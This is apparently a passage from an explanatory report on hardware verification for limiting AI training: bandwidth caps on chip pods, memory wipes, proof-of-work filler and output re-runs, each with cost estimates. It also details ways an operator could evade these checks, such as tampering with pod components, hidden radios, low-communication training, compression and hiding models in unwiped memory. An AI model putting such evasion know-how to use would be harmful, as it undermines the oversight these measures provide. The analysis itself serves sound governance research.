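Smaller pods would also limit the size of the models that operators could serve. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than the 640 gigabytes of fast memory in a server with eight H100s.

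A chipmaker could build the limit into new chips, but Scher and Thiergart prefer to change the network equipment in existing halls, which they think is feasible in under two years. The limit has to be physical, because an operator could remove a software setting remotely without disturbing a seal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could still get around the limit by tampering with the component that decides which chips belong to a pod, or by passing data through the server's ordinary processor instead of the restricted links. Scher and Thiergart also worry about hidden radios, because a link of about 500 megabits a second, as fast as a 5G phone's, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

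### One gradient update over a fast and a slow link

In ordinary training, each pod works on its own examples, sends out its gradient and receives the average of all the pods' gradients. For the 405-billion-weight model, the gradient is as large as the model, 810 gigabytes. The pods repeat this exchange about every 6.2 seconds, so each needs around 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. When the same pod serves customers, it takes in at most about 85 kilobytes of text a second. Scher and Thiergart base their proposal on this difference in incoming data, a factor of about 1.5 million.

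transfer time = size of the update ÷ speed of the link

An H100 normally has a network link of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, so a pod of 128 has about 6,400 gigabytes a second in total. The last column of the table is for an operator who has compressed the gradient a hundredfold.

| Link out of the pod | Full update (810 GB) | Compressed update (8.1 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, 6,400 GB a second | 0.13 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
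| 1 GB a second for the whole pod | 13.5 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Internet-speed cable, 100 MB a second | 2.3 hours | 81 seconds |
| Scher and Thiergart's limit, 125 KB a second | 75 days | 18 hours |

Besides compressing their updates, the pods can save bandwidth by training separately for many steps before they exchange anything. If they exchanged a compressed update every 100 steps, or about every ten minutes, both middle links would be fast enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore set their example limit at one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, about a hundredth of what such a run would need. At that limit, the pods would spend 18 hours on an exchange after every ten minutes of computing, and a one-month run would take more than eight years.

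An operator could also split the model between pods, with the first layers in one pod and the next layers in another. The pods would exchange the values the model calculates for each token, which are much smaller than a gradient but still far larger than the token. In Scher and Thiergart's example of 128 pods, the slow links would let through 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, whereas Llama's training processed about 2.6 million.

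The limit would also hinder an honest operator, who would need 75 days to load the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that restores the fast connection briefly, perhaps every 48 hours. During that time, a pod could send out a complete set of half-trained weights in 16 seconds over even a single 400-gigabit link. The fast connection should therefore run inwards only, and inspectors should check the hash of whatever arrives against an approved model.

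### Erasing the chips' memory

Slow links delay a hidden model but don't keep it out. In the scheme described earlier for secretly generating rollouts, a new three-gigabyte model takes about eight hours to reach a rack. A memory wipe during the transfer would erase the weights that had already arrived.

Since the verifier cannot trust the operator to delete anything, it makes the machine fill its memory with something else:

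1. The verifier sends a random starting number, from which the machine calculates enough data to fill its entire memory.
2. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a deadline too short for the machine to calculate them afresh.
3. If the answers are correct and on time, the memory had no room for a hidden model, and the operator reloads the approved one.

The second step is a memory challenge, which has to be very thorough because a hidden model can take up a tiny fraction of a rack's memory. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes, so a one-gigabyte model would occupy about 0.005% of it. By the sampling formula used for re-runs, the verifier would need about 58,000 questions for a 95% chance of checking part of that gigabyte.

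A machine could also fetch the answers from another server. Cankaya notes that a server reads its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds and gets data from another server in one or two microseconds, but to his knowledge nobody has demonstrated a challenge that distinguishes the two over a network. Until someone does, inspectors would have to disconnect the machines from each other or wipe all of them at once.

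*Memory Wipes*, from the engineering company Amodo Design, describes a first version of a wipe on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, that overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached drive. The company then measured the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and estimated that wiping one compute tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, excluding disks, would take about 43 minutes. Most of the computation produces intermediate values that the machine then discards, which stops a cheater from storing only part of the data and quickly working out the rest.

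Disks are much slower to overwrite. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 once its fast cache had filled, and took 95 minutes to overwrite. Amodo Design expects overwriting the 15 terabytes in a GB200 tray to take more than 24 hours, although writing to several drives in parallel might help. A hall that needed frequent wipes would probably have to keep its drives outside the sealed pods.

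These times are far too long for the wipe every few minutes that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes. A tray that worked for five minutes and then spent 43 minutes on a wipe would be available about 10% of the time. By the essay's upload figures, however, a wipe every seven hours would stop a three-gigabyte model from arriving complete, and would take up about 9% of the tray's time. Wiping every few minutes guards against smaller models. To upload a 100-gigabyte model between wipes one minute apart, an operator would have to split it into about 20,000 independent parts of five megabytes. According to the essay, no one is known to have done this with a near-frontier model.

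Some memory will be left unwiped because it holds the operating system and drivers the machine needs to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design hopes to get this below one gigabyte. If one gigabyte were left on each of the 18 trays in a GB200 rack, there would be enough room to hide six three-gigabyte models. Network switches also have memory, and the company has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

### Filling the spare capacity

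The third restriction combines compute accounting with a requirement that verified work fill almost all of the hall's capacity. Few services keep every chip busy, so the operator would make up the shortfall with filler, which is work whose only use is that the verifier can measure it.

Good filler takes a lot of computation to do and little to check. Cryptographers call such a task a proof of work, and Dwork and Naor proposed it in the early 1990s to make junk mail require computation to send. The familiar version, a search for a number with an unusual hash, would suit AI chips badly because it could leave their multiplication circuits free for training. Multiplying large tables of random whole numbers would occupy those circuits. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 tables takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, or five milliseconds on an H100 at 40% utilisation. Freivalds' method checks the answer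 by multiplying each table by a random list of numbers instead. Twenty such checks would miss a wrong answer less than once in a million times and take only about 0.6% as many operations as the full multiplication.

Suppose customers use 60% of the inspector's hall. Filler on another 35% would bring the total to 95%, the share that *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes. The 3,500 chips involved would draw about 4.4 megawatts just to run filler. Switching them off and sealing the switches would be cheaper, but customers' demand changes by the hour, and a chip running filler can switch to a customer's request immediately.

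The 95% target is aimed at secret rollouts, and the remaining 5% would still allow a 10^24 FLOP run. The target also depends on the verifier knowing the fastest way to do the filler work. If the operator finds a method twice as fast, half of the filler time is free for other computation.

Memory can be filled in the same way. Cankaya mentions unpublished work in which the verifier would fill a machine's memory and caches with data, then request random pieces of it under a deadline. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests proof-of-work and memory-intensive programs as measurable loads on a chip, but does not propose them as an enforcement protocol. *notes on software based compute usage verification* asks whether cryptography alone could prove that a chip does little besides a permitted computation. Such a proof might make a pause in AI development politically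 easier, but the author doubts that the problem is well motivated, because simpler solutions may exist.

### How long a restriction would hold

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that slow links alone would hardly slow training, and sets three thresholds, any one of which would probably make it impractical with current algorithms:

- Proofs of work or memory account for more than 95% of the computation.
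- Memory wipes take place every few minutes.
- Re-runs of the output leave the operator less than 0.01% of the traffic in which to hide data.

The third restriction limits how many rollouts can leave the hall. The prototypes the essay considers would let out about 1% of them, so an operator could send the best rollout in every hundred, which might be enough. At 0.01%, the operator could send only one in 10,000. In an April 2025 experiment the essay cites, reinforcement learning already began to work less well when the developer kept one in 16.

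The author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around any of these measures, if they can do it at all. Governments might also need about a year to install the measures, which would give them about two years to develop something more durable, such as security features built into the chips. The estimate assumes that AI systems are not themselves doing research quickly. If they were, the author sees no fundamental reason why the restrictions would hold. When the essay appeared, nobody had built a demonstration that met any of the thresholds, though the author later added that proofs of memory and re-runs of output were probably workable at short notice.

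### Training with little communication

The longer pods can train separately, the less a slow link matters. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the pods then average the changes. In early results that Scher and Thiergart reviewed in 2024, a model with 150 million weights did about as well as in ordinary training when the pods exchanged updates every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse than in ordinary training with an exchange every 125 steps, and worse still with one every 500.

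Later results favour the evader. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites Google research, most recently from January 2025, as evidence that pods can exchange updates about 2,000 times less often with little loss. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that startups had pre-trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Even the largest of these is only a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1's largest version, so neither side can be sure how the method would perform at the scale relevant to an agreement.

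For the 405-billion-weight model, the required speed depends on how long the pods can wait between compressed updates of 8.1 gigabytes.

| Pods exchange updates | Speed needed | Slowdown at 125 KB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 steps (10 minutes) | 13 MB a second | About 100 times |
| Every 2,000 steps (3.4 hours) | 650 KB a second | About 5 times |
| Every 10,000 chip-hours (3.3 days) | 29 KB a second | None |

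The last row comes from an experiment, also cited in the essay, in which developers trained separate expert models for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging them. The table assumes that this result carries over to one large model, which may not be true, and that compression works as well after thousands of separate steps as after one. If both assumptions hold, the one-megabit limit would not slow the run.

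The verifier could answer with a lower limit. Text can perhaps be compressed to less than one bit per token, whereas Scher and Thiergart assumed 17. At one bit, a pod would need only about five kilobytes a second to serve customers, and an 8.1-gigabyte update would take 19 days at that rate. Scher and Thiergart think it unlikely that better algorithms will completely close the gap between gradients and text, though the limits may have to change over time. The essay expresses less confidence, because in principle a gradient contains no more information than the training text that produced it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts modest benefits from fixed sets in the near term and increasingly doubtful ones later.

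### Reinforcement learning inside one pod

Some training needs no exchange between pods. A single pod of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model in about 23 days. The inspector's hall has room for 78 such pods, and each could generate its own rollouts and update its own copy of a model without any unusual traffic on the cables between pods. Smaller pods would take longer, but a pod of 16 chips would still reach the limit in six months, and it could no longer serve the largest models efficiently.

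The gap between gradients and text also disappears when most of a run is spent generating text. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that bandwidth limits might fail if developers came to spend most of their computation generating training data. The rollout measurements described earlier suggest that some reinforcement learning already spends most of its computation this way.

Separate pods would also remain useful for research. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how developers could train thousands of small models in parallel and send only the experimental results over the slow links. In its example, each rack of 100 chips trains a model the size of GPT-3 every few hours, which looks too fast. Training the original GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 100 H100s three months. Developers could train much smaller models on that schedule and still learn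 a good deal from them.

### The cost to permitted work

Text is unusually compact, so limits designed around it would hurt other services. At 125 kilobytes a second, a one-megabyte image would occupy a pod's entire link for eight seconds, and a 40-megabyte video clip for more than five minutes. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping many pods for text only and watching the others more closely. Incoming video is just as hard to allow, because if a pod could receive ten megabytes a second, an operator could send it a new three-gigabyte model in five minutes.

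The restrictions would hinder permitted training as much as banned training, so a hall that ran permitted training alongside other work would need some unrestricted pods, which inspectors would have to check by other means. The restrictions could also hinder scientific programs such as weather simulations, which divide the map among many chips that have to exchange the conditions along their borders at every step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training and still allow such work. Wipes would also interrupt service, because each one erases the conversations the machine is handling, and the operator would need spare machines to take over.

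Restrictions in cables and switches are easy to loosen if the two states later decide that larger training runs are safe, but a state that leaves the agreement can remove them just as easily. A limit built into the chips would be harder to undo, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a state with years to prepare could make its own chips without it.
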